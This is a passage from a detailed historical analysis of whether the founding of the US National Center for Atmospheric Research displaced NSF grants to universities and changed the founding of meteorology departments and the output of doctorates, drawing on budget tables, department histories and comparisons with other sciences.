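These forecasts differ even on whether Defense money for universities would rise or fall. That disagreement is serious because the Defense Department was still the main federal supporter of university atmospheric science departments. At first, a modest change in its funding would have affected them more than anything NSF did.

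### What a dollar for the center could cost

Suppose that in some year NSF would have given universities $10 million for atmospheric research if there had been no center. It now gives a center $5 million. The cost to the universities depends on what happens to the total (all amounts in millions of dollars, except in the last column):

| Case | University grants | Center | NSF total | Effect on universities per center dollar |
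|---|---|---|---|---|
| No center | 10 | 0 | 10 | – |
| Full displacement | 5 | 5 | 10 | Lose $1.00 |
| Partial displacement | 8 | 5 | 13 | Lose 40 cents |
| No displacement | 10 | 5 | 15 | No change |
| Center attracts money for everyone | 11 | 5 | 16 | Gain 20 cents |

The last column comes from a simple calculation:

loss per center dollar = (grants without the center − grants with it) ÷ the center's budget

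If NSF fixes the total for atmospheric science, every dollar for NCAR comes out of university grants. If it judges the center separately, the money comes from other sciences or from a larger appropriation, and atmospheric grants stay the same. Real budgets usually fall between these two cases. Even when no rule limits the field's total, an official who has just approved a large sum for a center may feel that the field has had its share for the year.

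If NCAR's budget and university grant funding rose together, that would be weak evidence either way. A better test is whether grants fell in a year when NCAR's budget jumped for a reason unrelated to universities, such as the purchase of a computer. Another sign of displacement would be professors winning a smaller share of the grants they applied for, or getting smaller awards. The current plan to break up NCAR may provide a further test by showing whether the center's money goes to grants once it is gone.

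### Whether NSF's budget grew to make room

NSF's budget was growing fast in NCAR's first years. Between fiscal 1962 and 1963, NCAR's funding rose by $4.1 million, while NSF's total spending rose by $60 million. Project grants for mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences, the group that included atmospheric science, rose by a third, from $45.1 million to $59.9 million. Grants in biology and medicine, which had no connection with NCAR, rose by a fifth. So NCAR did not visibly hold back grants to the group of sciences closest to it. But atmospheric science was only one field in that group, and its grants could have stalled without much effect on the total.

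In fiscal 1963, the year NCAR's budget nearly quintupled, NSF also began listing money for university atmospheric research facilities. The amount was $750,000, only about a seventh of NCAR's budget. Funding for NSF's separate weather modification program fell slightly, from $1.33 million to $1.28 million.

The accounts listed NCAR under its own heading with the national observatories, apart from project grants. That would have made it easier for NSF's leaders to consider the center separately. But at a lower level of the agency, one section still managed both NCAR and the grants, according to NSF's annual report (National Science Foundation, 1963).

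It is unclear whether universities could have used more money. Across all sciences, the National Science Foundation spent $69 million on research projects in fiscal 1961, while scientists had asked for $256 million (NSF 1961). If atmospheric science was typical, departments had plenty of unfunded proposals, and any money that NCAR took from grants was a loss to them. But in June 1958 Paul Klopsteg of NSF told the Academy's Committee on Meteorology that the agency would give the field substantial support if it received good proposals. This suggests that a lack of good proposals held the field back at least as much as a lack of money. The field had few professors to write them, so Klopsteg's condition probably mattered for the first year or two, but it is hard to believe that it still did by 1964.

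Besides the sixfold rise in the number of universities with grants, Mazuzan found in his 1988 paper that the money awarded grew by more than 150 percent between 1959 and 1963. Physics Today cites both numbers as signs that "smaller-scale funding grew too", so his total probably covers grants and excludes NCAR. The article doesn't define the total, though, and if it includes NCAR, university grants may have grown by less.

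Growth of 150 percent means the 1963 total was 2.5 times the 1959 total. If the 1963 total included NCAR's $5.2 million, university grants rose only if the 1959 total was above about $3.5 million, and fell if it was lower.

*The Changing Context for Atmospheric Science*, part of a 2007 National Academies review of NSF's support for the field, puts NSF's 1959 spending on atmospheric science at $53.9 million in 1996 dollars. That is roughly $10 million in 1959 dollars, well above the line. But if Mazuzan had started from $10 million, his total for 1963 would be about $25 million, which looks too large beside the $59.9 million that NSF spent on project grants for mathematics, engineering and all the physical sciences. He was probably counting something narrower, so it remains unclear whether he included NCAR.

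The sixfold rise doesn't have this problem, since NCAR would add at most one to a count of institutions. Together, the two findings imply that the average amount per university fell by more than half, though this is a rough estimate because the periods are a year apart. The average may have fallen because many of the newcomers started with small grants, but a professor in an established department could still have seen little of the new money.

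The same National Academies series shows that NSF's atmospheric spending was already growing before NCAR began. It more than tripled between 1958, the year after Sputnik, and 1959, the year before NSF signed its contract with UCAR.

### The lean years

The late 1960s should be a better test, because NSF had much less new money to divide. Between fiscal 1966 and 1970, NCAR's budget rose by about 8 percent while prices rose by about 20 percent, so the center could buy less in 1970 than in 1966. In 1968 it received $11.8 million, but $2.1 million of this was for aircraft, and the remaining $9.7 million was less than its whole 1966 budget.

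NCAR gave up a good deal in these years, which suggests that it was not well protected at the universities' expense. It dropped a $2.65 million plan to rent and support a faster computer in 1970, along with all new construction. Its atmospheric laboratory started no major new programs in 1969–70, and Roberts went to private foundations for most of the cost of a building for postdoctoral researchers. University departments may have faced equally tight budgets, though, and $11 million would have paid for many grants.

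NCAR's purchase of a computer in May 1967 comes closest to the kind of test described above. Of the $2.67 million cost, NSF supplied $2.47 million in new funds, and NCAR paid the remaining $207,000 from its own budget. Hallgren doesn't say which part of NSF, if any, gave up money to provide the new funds. Grant totals for atmospheric science alone that year would help settle the point.

University scientists apparently thought that the atmospheric budget was a limited pool. In their 1966 evaluation of NCAR, they recommended that NSF's physics section share the cost of the center's balloon facility with its atmospheric section. Hallgren gives no reason for the request, but the most likely one is that astronomers and physicists were also flying instruments on the balloons while the atmospheric section paid for the facility. The request would make little sense unless the committee expected some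 of the savings to stay in atmospheric science.

NSF then asked Congress for $15.2 million for NCAR for fiscal 1971, 37 percent more than the budget it had set for 1970. NCAR hoped to rent its faster computer and plan new construction with the money. It had also asked for $1.7 million to run a hail experiment that NSF had assigned to it, with scientists from Chicago, Colorado State and several other institutions.

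Every discipline received more money for project grants that year, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF 1971 Annual Report* (1971), which suggests that NCAR's gain did not come straight out of grants. Atmospheric science was not, however, among the four fields NSF chose for special emphasis. NSF added that some of the increase only replaced support that other agencies had been forced to drop, so that part left researchers no better off. NSF described these losses as a general problem for research, which makes it unlikely that NCAR was their main cause.

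### The safeguards

The Defense and Commerce Departments gave Houghton very weak assurances in 1958. Officials told him only that, in principle, they intended to keep supporting all types of research institutions. Either department could have moved money from universities to government laboratories and still kept its word.

If universities had lost defense money, it would also have been hard to tell whether NCAR was the cause, because defense support for the field was erratic before the center existed. In the fall of 1957 the High Altitude Observatory heard that the Air Force planned to cut its research spending sharply. By the end of October, after protests from scientists and the launch of Sputnik, the Air Force had promised to continue its support. Since the Air Force changed its plans this quickly, it might have cut university contracts in the 1960s for reasons unrelated to NCAR.

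UCAR's rules on outside money were a more practical safeguard. In 1958 the department chairmen had not wanted the institute to get all of its government support from one agency, but the trustees moved steadily away from that view. In April 1963 they resolved that NCAR should seek no more from other federal agencies than about 10 percent of its NSF budget. The agencies' different budget calendars made this limit awkward to administer, and it came under pressure when NSF cut NCAR's requests and the computer money did not arrive. NCAR could have responded by seeking more money elsewhere.

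In April 1964, the trustees confirmed that NSF alone would pay for NCAR's routine research and facilities. Roberts expected this policy to reduce competition with the universities. He also thought that one agency with full responsibility would support NCAR more reliably than several with partial responsibility.

The policy did remove one kind of competition. A professor asking the Navy for a research contract would not normally compete with an NCAR scientist for the same money. This protection was valuable because most of the departments' federal support had come from the Defense Department.

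It also put the full routine cost of NCAR on NSF, the agency universities were counting on for new grants. If NSF judged NCAR's budget separately from university grants, the departments were protected from competing with the center at both the Defense Department and NSF. If NSF worked from a fixed total for atmospheric science, the policy only moved that competition from the Defense Department to NSF. Roberts's argument therefore depended on how NSF chose to treat NCAR's budget line.

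The trustees allowed special projects, and NCAR had several. NASA paid it to fly scientific balloons and to build an instrument for observing the sun from a satellite. The Navy supported a similar instrument carried by balloon, and the Air Force paid for staff at a solar observatory in New Mexico. Most of this was specialized work that few meteorology departments would have bid for.

By the mid-2000s, the rule no longer kept NCAR out of most competitions at other agencies. About a third of its funding came from sources other than NSF, according to the National Academies' *Modes of Support and Key Activities*, another chapter of the 2007 review. Based on the chapter's budget figures, that was roughly $50 million a year. NCAR had taken on more applied research, which other agencies often paid for. Some of that money may have been for work that no university wanted to do.

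### How NSF divided the money later

The 2007 review contains the clearest figures on how NSF split its atmospheric budget:

| Use of the money | Mid-1970s (%) | 2004 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Core research grants | 50 | 38 |
| Science at NCAR | 23 | 18 |
| Facilities at NCAR and universities | 23 | 33 |

Between 1972 and 2004, grants and NCAR's own science both lost a large part of their share of the budget. In both years, NSF spent a little over two dollars on core grants for each dollar it spent on NCAR science. The total budget grew from $122 million to $196 million (in 1996 dollars), so the smaller share for grants still came to about the same amount of money.

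The review committee knew that some people thought NCAR and UCAR had grown too large, perhaps at the expense of university research. It replied that NSF's support for NCAR had closely tracked its support for individual researchers over 30 years. This is good evidence that NCAR was not taking over the grants budget during that period, but weaker evidence that it displaced no grants. If an agency gives two budgets steady shares of one total, they will track each other even when every dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. The comparison also starts in the 1970s, when NCAR already had its share.

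Spending on facilities is harder to assign to NCAR or the universities because the table combines NCAR's computers and aircraft with instruments that universities run, such as Colorado State's radar and Wyoming's research plane. But the committee traced much of the growth since the 1980s to increases outside NCAR of $27 million for facilities that other organizations operated and $25 million for NSF's agency-wide research priorities.

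In fiscal 2003 atmospheric scientists submitted about 800 proposals to NSF and won about 300 awards, a success rate of nearly 38 percent, compared with about 28 percent for all of NSF. Their average award was slightly smaller, at $127,000 a year compared with $136,000 across the agency. If NCAR had severely reduced university grants, atmospheric scientists would probably have done clearly worse than other applicants. But success rates also depend on how many people apply, so this comparison can't rule out a moderate loss.

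NCAR's budget also paid for things that professors would otherwise have had to put in their grants. An award could come with time on a computer or a research aircraft, the value of which is not included in the average of $127,000. NCAR scientists often worked on university projects as co-investigators without taking any of the grant. So even when a dollar for NCAR displaced a grant dollar, a professor might have got some of its value back as aircraft time or help from an NCAR scientist. Professors whose research suited NCAR's equipment gained the most.

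The committee expected the next conflict to be over facilities. It warned that if NSF's atmospheric budget grew no faster than inflation, money for new computers and instruments would have to come from research. NCAR's scientists, as well as professors, could then lose research funding.

The review also describes how additional money for a field can later lead to more competition for its grants. From 1989 to 2000 NSF supported a storm-prediction center at the University of Oklahoma, and from 1991 to 2001 it supported a climate center led by the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Both belonged to an agency-wide program, so most of their money came from outside the atmospheric budget. When the program's support ended, their researchers continued the work by competing with the rest of the field for NSF's core atmospheric funds.

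## How many new departments were founded, and why

Before NCAR existed, American universities were founding about one meteorology department a year, and there is little sign that they slowed afterwards. In the cases with good records, NCAR was seldom the reason for a new department. More often, the reason was that a professor wanted to leave an existing department and could bring staff, students or research money.

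### Departments, doctoral programs and UCAR members

The number depends heavily on what one counts. Lewis (2010), in *Why Norman?*, his history of the Oklahoma program, counts sixteen departments by the late 1950s. Twelve of them had been founded since the war, a little under one a year. Only eleven universities offered a doctorate, and four of those gave the degree in another science.

In June 1962 a UCAR committee reported that 20 to 25 institutions had an interest in the atmospheric sciences. An institution could have an interest without having a department, so this figure doesn't show that four to nine departments had been added to the earlier sixteen in about four years. Some of the growth was real, because the committee reported that October that more universities were offering PhDs in the field.

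UCAR's membership is the easiest thing to count and the least useful. Hallgren records these elections:

| Year | Members at year's end | New members |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 13 | The original group |
| 1960 | 14 | Washington |
| 1964 | 19 | Colorado, Colorado State, Texas, Alaska, Utah |
| 1965 | 21 | Minnesota, Hawaii |
| 1966 | 23 | Denver, Oklahoma |
| 1967 | 24 | Maryland |
| 1968 | 27 | Missouri, Catholic University, Miami |

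The number of member universities stayed at 14 for four years because the trustees had capped it, and jumped in 1964 because they had removed the cap. At least three of the five universities that joined that year had been active in the field before NCAR existed. Texas had a young meteorology program with its own instrument tower by 1951. In February 1958, the department chairmen invited Utah's J. Vern Hales to join their planning committee. Colorado had been teaching graduate students about the sun and the upper atmosphere since 1957.

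The trustees also soon changed the entry rule. In October 1963 they decided to consider only universities that had granted two doctorates in atmospheric science within three years. Six months later they relaxed this for universities with a "clear and continuing commitment" to a doctoral program in the field or a closely related one, provided the program was productive. A university could then join before it had granted any doctorates.

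The ninefold rise in UCAR's membership since 1960 shows very little about atmospheric science departments. Both universities and UCAR wanted a larger membership for reasons that had little to do with new departments. Universities wanted the prestige, and Droessler told the trustees that UCAR would find support more easily if it represented more of the field. UCAR now has 129 members by the latest count (126 on an undated UCAR page), and their subjects include hydrology and oceanography.

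The membership list gives a rough idea of the pace in the 1960s. Thirteen universities joined UCAR between 1964 and 1968. Colorado, Texas and Utah had older programs, so at most ten of the thirteen entered the field after 1960. Ten in eight years would be slightly faster than the postwar rate. The true number could be lower, since some of the ten may also have had older programs, or higher, since some universities started programs without joining UCAR. These figures make it doubtful that NCAR's hiring stopped universities from founding departments, but they are poor evidence that NCAR sped up the pace.

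Even a careful list of departments would sometimes mislead. Texas A&M added meteorology to its oceanography department in 1952 and split the two in 1966, so a 14-year-old program would appear as a new department. Chicago's department ended in a merger in 1961, but the university was still awarding doctorates in meteorology in 1963. Oklahoma's meteorology program had been running since 1960, but it became a department nearly three months after UCAR elected Oklahoma as a member in April 1966.

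### Oklahoma

Walter Saucier, a Louisianan with a doctorate from Chicago, wanted to start a meteorology department in the South. He joined Texas A&M in 1952 and built up meteorology there, but fell out with the head of the oceanography department and began looking for another university in 1958. Louisiana State, his first choice, wasn't interested. In April 1959 he sent the president of the University of Oklahoma a letter he later called "a shot in the dark", and the university offered him a professorship the following February.

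According to Lewis, the University of Oklahoma had become interested in meteorology because NSF was considering its home town, Norman, as the site of the national institute that became NCAR. The university offered land on its north campus that the Navy had used for training during the war. The institute went to Boulder, and the university's meteorology program later moved onto part of that land.

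Lewis cites no document for the connection, and Norman can't have been a serious candidate for long, because it lies outside all four regions that UCAR's site committee recommended in October 1959. But if he is right, the plan for NCAR helped start a department before NCAR had hired anyone, at a university that lost the contest.

After that the program depended on outside funding. The Air Force sent two groups of graduates a year to study there, as well as undergraduates, and NSF paid for research on storms and similar weather systems. NSF was slower to support a faculty position, because it wasn't sure how committed the university was.

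Saucier brought most of his staff with him from Texas A&M, including the researcher Yoshikazu Sasaki and four doctoral candidates who taught. One university department thus took staff from another, which critics feared NCAR would do.

Sasaki's students needed a faster computer than the university's IBM 1401. On Friday nights he drove them to Ponca City, where the oil company Conoco let them use its IBM 7090, and they got home in the early hours of Saturday. Under the supporters' theory, a young program like this should have relied on NCAR's computer instead.

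The National Severe Storms Laboratory, another federal laboratory, helped far more. The Weather Bureau put it in Norman in 1963, partly because the university there already had a successful meteorology program. The laboratory's director, Edwin Kessler, taught cloud physics and sat on doctoral committees, and another of its scientists helped students build laboratory models of tornadoes. So a nearby research center could be very good for a department, though it probably mattered that the department was there first.

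The worst damage came from inside the university. In 1963–64, a new dean of engineering closed the program that housed meteorology. The geology and geography departments then opposed its move to the College of Arts and Sciences because they didn't want competition for students in their electives. Of the three professors who arrived between 1965 and 1967, two left within nine months, one of them for Florida State. Saucier had left by May 1969. Lewis thinks the program lacked a senior administrator who would defend it, and nothing in his account suggests that NCAR was hiring its people away.

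### Colorado State and the University of Colorado

Herbert Riehl, a tropical meteorologist at Chicago, had first thought of starting an institute in Boulder. He had taught Colorado's first meteorology course there in the summer of 1955, to 20 or 30 students, at Walter Orr Roberts's invitation. In the American Meteorological Society's *Interview with Herbert Riehl* (1989), he said nothing came of the idea because an institute beside NCAR did not look attractive, as NCAR's staff would be "breathing down your neck all of the time". The staff of the High Altitude Observatory, who studied the sun, didn't want it either, because they feared that meteorology, a more popular subject, would take over.

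This is the best evidence in any of these cases that NCAR discouraged someone from starting a new program. But Riehl was recalling decisions from almost thirty years earlier, and he said the observatory's opposition would have stopped him anyway. He also stayed in the field. Engineers at Colorado State University in Fort Collins, about an hour's drive north, were using a wind tunnel to study how air flows over mountains, and they invited him to start a program there.

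Riehl also had reasons to leave Chicago unrelated to Colorado's new laboratory. Lewis, Fearon and Klieforth, in *Herbert Riehl* (2012), describe his unease about Chicago's plan to merge meteorology with geology. His young daughter had been in an oxygen tent with pneumonia, and the family had been advised to find a drier climate.

Colorado State recognized the department in March 1962. Riehl hired several people from Chicago, including William Gray, who was still finishing his doctorate. He paid one visiting scientist from a contract with the Weather Bureau's hurricane project. The department had to compete with NCAR for staff from the start, but it grew steadily. It had eight faculty members by 1967, according to Colorado State University's *History*, and 13 faculty members and more than 70 graduate students by 1982, according to the university's *The Department of Atmospheric Science at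 CSU* (1982).

NCAR also gave Colorado State some help. In January 1965 UCAR's executive committee approved, in principle, an affiliate professorship there for the NCAR scientist Patrick Squires. Under the rules that followed, an affiliate would spend at least one full semester in three years at the university. NCAR would pay half the salary for that time and the full cost of shorter visits, up to six weeks a year. Any university could ask for such an arrangement, but it must have been easier for Colorado State, which was an hour away. From 1968 to 1970 NCAR and Colorado State also worked with government scientists to study hailstorms in northeast Colorado.

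Riehl evidently wanted to be close to NCAR in some ways, since he was one of the four scientists from universities outside UCAR who met with its committee to discuss membership.

The University of Colorado gave up much more. It had sponsored the High Altitude Observatory since 1946, at first with Harvard and then alone. In 1956 its regents created a graduate department of astro-geophysics, which relied on scientists from the observatory and the National Bureau of Standards to teach. By 1960 the department had about 20 students, and several others had already earned doctorates.

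Roberts then made clear that he would find the job of running NCAR much more attractive if the center came to Boulder and absorbed the observatory. UCAR agreed. The observatory had 58 staff at the time, including 14 scientists with doctorates. The university's president, Quigg Newton, reported that the regents regretted the loss but thought Colorado would gain more than the university lost.

UCAR's trustees didn't want the center to have special ties to one university, and they eventually ended the joint appointments. From 1 July 1964, scientists who had worked for both the university and the observatory had to choose between a position at the university and one at NCAR. That could have seriously hurt a department whose teachers had come from the observatory from the start. Hallgren doesn't say how many scientists were affected or which employer they chose.

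In practice the separation was incomplete. Budget cuts to NCAR's new laboratory kept the observatory's staff in their campus building, which the department also used. The observatory and the department later co-sponsored several summer colloquia. The university leased research space to NCAR, and in April 1964 the university became the first new member of UCAR in four years. Because the observatory mostly studied the sun, its transfer took few, if any, people from meteorology.

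Being in Boulder still seems to have hurt the university at first. It lost its formal hold on a strong laboratory and perhaps its chance of getting Riehl. Colorado State did better out of NCAR's arrival because it was close enough to share people and field projects with NCAR, and Riehl could run his department without a much larger institution on the same site.

### Michigan and Chicago

Michigan was a founding member of UCAR, so NCAR can't be the reason it entered the field, but the university did gain a scientist from NCAR. Roberts recruited Aksel Wiin-Nielsen in 1961, and Wiin-Nielsen helped choose NCAR's large computer. By the spring of 1964 he had moved to Michigan, and he soon represented the university on UCAR's Council of Members. Supporters had hoped that NCAR scientists would move to universities, but one example doesn't show that such moves were common, and Wiin-Nielsen might have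 become a professor without working in Boulder.

The critics' case looks stronger at the University of Chicago. Its meteorology department, one of the country's leading ones, had awarded 38 doctorates by 1961, when it stopped being a separate department just as NCAR was hiring its first scientists. Horace Byers, who became the department's chairman in the 1950s, had also spent a good deal of time planning NCAR.

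But the merger had its own causes. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had built the department, had gone back to Stockholm. Support was growing at Chicago for a broad department of geophysical sciences, which supporters argued would bring together people in different fields who studied fluid motion. Nothing in the account by Lewis and colleagues suggests that the department had lost staff to NCAR. The merger helped drive Riehl away, and Byers later left for Texas A&M.

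Chicago's former staff and students did more than NCAR to spread the field. Chicago was one of five universities that trained weather officers for the armed forces during the Second World War. Reid Bryson earned his doctorate there in 1948 and helped to establish Wisconsin's department the same year. Phil Church, a wartime instructor at Chicago, played a large part in founding Washington's. Saucier and Riehl also came from Chicago and helped to found departments a decade later. The founding of departments after 1960 looks partly like a continuation of the postwar wave, led by people with the same training.

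The Air Force kept enrollment high in some of these departments. It sent officers to 13 universities for a year of basic meteorology, and Texas A&M trained well over 1,000 of them before it left the program in 2003. According to the University of Utah, Air Force programs led to the largest undergraduate enrollments in its department's history.

Texas A&M's later history suggests that a national center does not by itself turn a small department into a strong one. The university belonged to UCAR from the beginning, and its scientists could use NCAR's facilities throughout. The department's present head, however, describes it as mostly a teaching department until it began to hire established researchers in the mid-1980s. Its outside research money then rose from about $100,000 a year to about $3 million by the late 1990s. Access to NCAR may have helped those researchers, but only after the university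 had hired them.

### How far these cases can be generalized

These histories are weak evidence that NCAR caused most of the growth in departments. It is much easier to imagine that NCAR did some harm the histories don't record.

Most of these histories come from people who admired the departments. Lewis was a student and then an assistant professor at Oklahoma, and he gave his history as a talk for its fiftieth anniversary. Colorado State and Texas A&M also wrote theirs for anniversaries. Anniversary histories tend to credit founders and loyal colleagues, and they could easily leave out a borrowed aircraft or a summer of training in Boulder. NCAR's absence from a history is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't help.

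The bigger problem is that anniversary accounts cover only departments that were founded. If a university had dropped plans to enter the field in 1961 because the two people it wanted had gone to NCAR, the critics would count that as a serious loss, but it would probably leave no trace outside the university's own files. Riehl's abandoned plan for Boulder is on record only because he later founded a department somewhere else and an interviewer asked him about it.

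The sample is also unrepresentative. Two of the cases are in Colorado, where NCAR's effect was bound to be unusual, and both Michigan and Chicago had programs before NCAR existed. Oklahoma is therefore the only new department outside Colorado with a detailed history. Alaska, Hawaii, Minnesota and Missouri could easily have had different experiences.

A better test would list every program that opened between about 1946 and 1975, with the previous employer of each of its first few professors. If NCAR was taking faculty away from the departments, new programs should have had trouble filling posts in the early 1960s and less trouble later. Former NCAR staff and visitors should be among the founders by the end of the decade if NCAR was supplying faculty instead. In the cases covered here, the founders and their first recruits came mainly from Chicago and Texas A&M, which suggests that the departments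 were competing mostly with each other, at least in the early 1960s.

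## Doctorates before and after 1960, compared with other sciences

American universities awarded about 10 doctorates a year in meteorology in the mid-1950s, 55 in atmospheric science in 1970, and about 150 a year recently. NCAR probably had little to do with the start of that rise, because the number had already doubled before the center could have had much effect. NCAR appears to have helped later growth if atmospheric science is compared with physics or geology, but to have hurt it if the comparison is with astronomy or oceanography. The doctorate figures can't show which comparison is right.

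The figures are more useful for testing the critics' prediction that output would stall for several years while the center hired. They show no sign of a long stall.

### The yearly numbers

| Period | Doctorates in each year | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–57 | – | 10 |
| 1960–64 | – | 21 |
| 1965–69 | 34, 34, 40, 47, 48 | 41 |
| 1970–74 | 55, 59, 78, 58, 57 | 61 |
| 1975–79 | 45, 76, 93, 77, 84 | 75 |
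| 1980–84 | 90, 75, 65, 97, 81 | 82 |
| 1985–89 | 80, 78, 87, 103, 87 | 87 |
| 1990–94 | 83, 108, 120, 99, 129 | 108 |
| 1995–99 | 130, 125, 149, 125, 124 | 131 |
| 2000–04 | 143, 116, 117, 139, 126 | 128 |
| 2019–23 | – | 154 |

Most of these figures come from the National Science Foundation (NSF)'s Survey of Earned Doctorates, which asks every new PhD in the country about their degree. The five-year totals for 1960–99 are in tables published with *After the Doctorate*, a chapter of NSF's 2006 history of American doctorates. The annual figures from 1966 on are in NSF's *Science and Engineering Degrees* (2007), and subtracting those for 1966–69 from the 1965–69 total gives 34 for 1965.

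The survey began in 1958. According to the National Science Foundation's *Detailed Doctoral Fields and Demographic Characteristics of Ph.D.s*, NSF relied for earlier years on public sources such as commencement programs, which sorted people into broader fields. The mid-1950s average comes from Mazuzan's paper, by way of Physics Today, so it may not match the later count exactly. The 2007 National Academies review gives 10 doctorates a year for the late 1950s in one place and 10 to 15 in another. This uncertainty is large for so small a field and affects some of the calculations below.

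The survey's categories also changed. Until 1974 its tables listed everyone in the field under one heading, meteorology. In the late 1970s separate headings appear for atmospheric dynamics, atmospheric physics and chemistry, and other atmospheric sciences. A student who wrote a thesis on ozone chemistry in 1968 may well have been counted as a chemist. Some of the increase from 45 doctorates in 1975 to 76 in 1976 could therefore be due to the new headings.

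Even with the wider headings, the count misses atmospheric scientists who trained in other fields. The National Academies committee pointed out that many atmospheric chemists train in chemistry or engineering departments, and many upper-atmosphere scientists in physics or astronomy. If NCAR's main achievement was to interest such people in the atmosphere, the figures would barely show it. They better measure what meteorology departments produced, which is closer to the question here.

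The most recent figures come from the *Roster of Institutions Awarding Degrees in Atmospheric Science and Meteorology* (American Institute of Physics, 2025), which uses the degree counts that universities report to the Department of Education rather than NSF's survey. It lists 769 doctorates from 42 universities in 2019–23. Before NCAR, 11 universities offered a doctorate in the field. The largest producers in 2019–23 were the State University of New York at Albany (53), Michigan (52), Penn State (49) and Colorado State (46).

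The true number is probably higher than AIP's. More than 50 UCAR members report no degrees under the code for atmospheric science, including Chicago and Johns Hopkins, which both helped found the consortium. Their students in the field, if any, are presumably counted under other subjects.

NSF's recent survey tables can't be used to extend the series, because they combine atmospheric science with ocean and marine science. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate* gives 621 doctorates for the combined group in 2024. Another table from the same office, *Geosciences, atmospheric, and ocean sciences research doctorate recipients*, gives 519 for the same year. The combined group must also include other subjects, because it has 312 doctorates for 1994, when the older tables show 129 in atmospheric and 125 in ocean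 sciences.

### Growth before NCAR could have caused it

Training a research scientist took three to five years, so a student who chose the field because of NCAR and started in the fall of 1960 would have finished between 1963 and 1965. NCAR could therefore hardly have raised the number of doctorates before about 1964.

Universities awarded 107 doctorates in atmospheric science in 1960–64, about 21 a year, twice the rate of the mid-1950s. Nearly all of those students had started before NCAR had any laboratories. The proposal for an institute may have attracted a few of them, but it is unlikely to have doubled the number of doctorates.

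The chairmen were right that departments could double the number of doctorates they awarded with existing resources, and apparently the departments didn't need the center to do it. The number reached the chairmen's target of 50 to 60 a year in 1970.

A loss of professors could have affected the number of doctorates sooner than a gain in students, since a doctoral student whose adviser left for Boulder might be delayed at once. The tables give only a total for 1960–64, which could hide a dip of a year or two. But the annual number was 34 by 1965 and never fell below that again. If NCAR's early hiring hurt doctoral training, the damage was too small or too brief to stop rapid growth.

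The early growth also gives a rough estimate of what would have happened without NCAR. Between the midpoints of 1953–57 and 1960–64, the number of doctorates awarded annually grew by about 11 percent a year. Ten more years at that rate would have brought it to about 63 a year in 1970–74. The actual average was 61, so on this estimate NCAR did not visibly raise or lower the number.

This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the true number in 1958 was 15, at the top of the National Academies' range, the early growth rate was closer to 9 percent and the projection for 1970–74 falls to about 52. In that case, NCAR could have added nine doctorates a year. Small fields also rarely keep growing at 11 percent for a decade without some new source of money or students, and NCAR may have helped sustain that growth.

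### Physics as a stand-in for the missing history

Comparing atmospheric science with another field avoids assuming that an old trend would have continued. The other field shows how much a science grew in the 1960s without NCAR, and any extra growth in atmospheric science may be due to the center. The best starting point is 1960–64, because the survey data are consistent for those years and NCAR had little effect yet.

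| Field | 1960–64 | 1965–69 | 1970–74 | Growth, first to last period (%) | Implied NCAR effect, doctorates a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric sciences | 107 | 203 | 307 | 187 | – |
| Earth sciences (geology and related fields) | 1,212 | 1,714 | 2,068 | 71 | +25 |
| Physics | 3,386 | 5,912 | 7,338 | 117 | +15 |
| All science and engineering | 38,267 | 66,183 | 94,862 | 148 | +8 |
| Astronomy | 134 | 404 | 617 | 360 | −37 |
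| Ocean sciences | 61 | 207 | 366 | 500 | −67 |

The calculation for physics goes like this:

difference in growth = 187% − 117% = 70 percentage points

Seventy percent of the 107 atmospheric doctorates awarded in 1960–64 is 75. Spread over 1970–74, that is 15 a year, or about a quarter of the field's doctorates in those years. A supporter could reasonably call 15 extra trained scientists a year an excellent return for a center with a budget of about $11 million.

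Attributing those 15 doctorates to NCAR assumes that atmospheric science would have grown exactly as fast as physics without the center, and that nothing else helped one field more than the other. It also assumes that NSF counted people the same way throughout and that NCAR did not change the number of physics doctorates. The last two assumptions are the easiest to accept. The relabeling came after 1974, and even if the center had drawn a dozen students a year away from physics, this would barely have changed an annual total of well over a thousand doctorates.

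The condition about equal growth can be partly tested by looking at the years before NCAR mattered. Physics had been stuck. As Harmon (1962), in *Physics PhD's…whence…whither…when?*, reported, American universities produced about 500 physics doctorates a year for almost a decade, and the number had only recently begun to rise, by about 7 percent a year. Putting that plateau beside the later totals gives these average growth rates:

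| From the middle of | To the middle of | Atmospheric science (% a year) | Physics (% a year) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–57 | 1960–64 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| 1960–64 | 1965–69 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 1965–69 | 1970–74 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates.) Doctorates in atmospheric science were growing faster than those in physics before NCAR could have had much influence, and the gap was wider then than it was afterwards. The gap was narrowest in the late 1960s, when the center's first effects should have appeared. If the early gap of 7 points had causes other than NCAR, the later gaps of 2 to 4 points may also have had other causes.

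This depends on the uncertain figure for the 1950s. If atmospheric science produced 15 doctorates in 1958 and physics was still at 500, the two fields grew at similar rates over the next four years, and physics is a much fairer comparison. If the atmospheric science figure was closer to 10, that field grew faster than physics. The evidence leans toward an earlier lead for atmospheric science but does not prove it.

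A difference of fifteen doctorates a year is also within the field's normal variation. The number of doctorates fell from 78 in 1972 to 58 in 1973, and no change at NCAR explains the drop.

### Geology, astronomy and oceanography

The survey tables give only a total for 1920–59 for these sciences. The comparison therefore has to start in 1960–64, and there is no way to check whether the fields were growing at similar rates before then.

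The comparison with geology makes NCAR look best, but it's probably the weakest of the comparisons. Geology was already a large, settled science, with more than ten times as many doctorates as meteorology, and it gained little from weather satellites and computer forecasting. Subtracting geology's growth from meteorology's therefore credits NCAR with the effect of everything that was new in atmospheric science in the 1960s.

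Astronomy is closer in size and shared the excitement about space, but it also had national centers. NSF was paying for observatories at Kitt Peak in Arizona and Green Bank in West Virginia, which astronomers from any university could apply to use. If shared facilities help departments, they presumably helped astronomy too, so subtracting astronomy's growth would subtract some of the benefit being measured. The comparison can show only whether atmospheric science did better than another field with national facilities, and atmospheric science did not.

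Oceanography is the hardest case for supporters of a single center to explain. Its doctorates grew sixfold even though its research was spread among several large institutions, including Scripps in California, Woods Hole in Massachusetts and the Lamont observatory in New York, none of which played NCAR's role.

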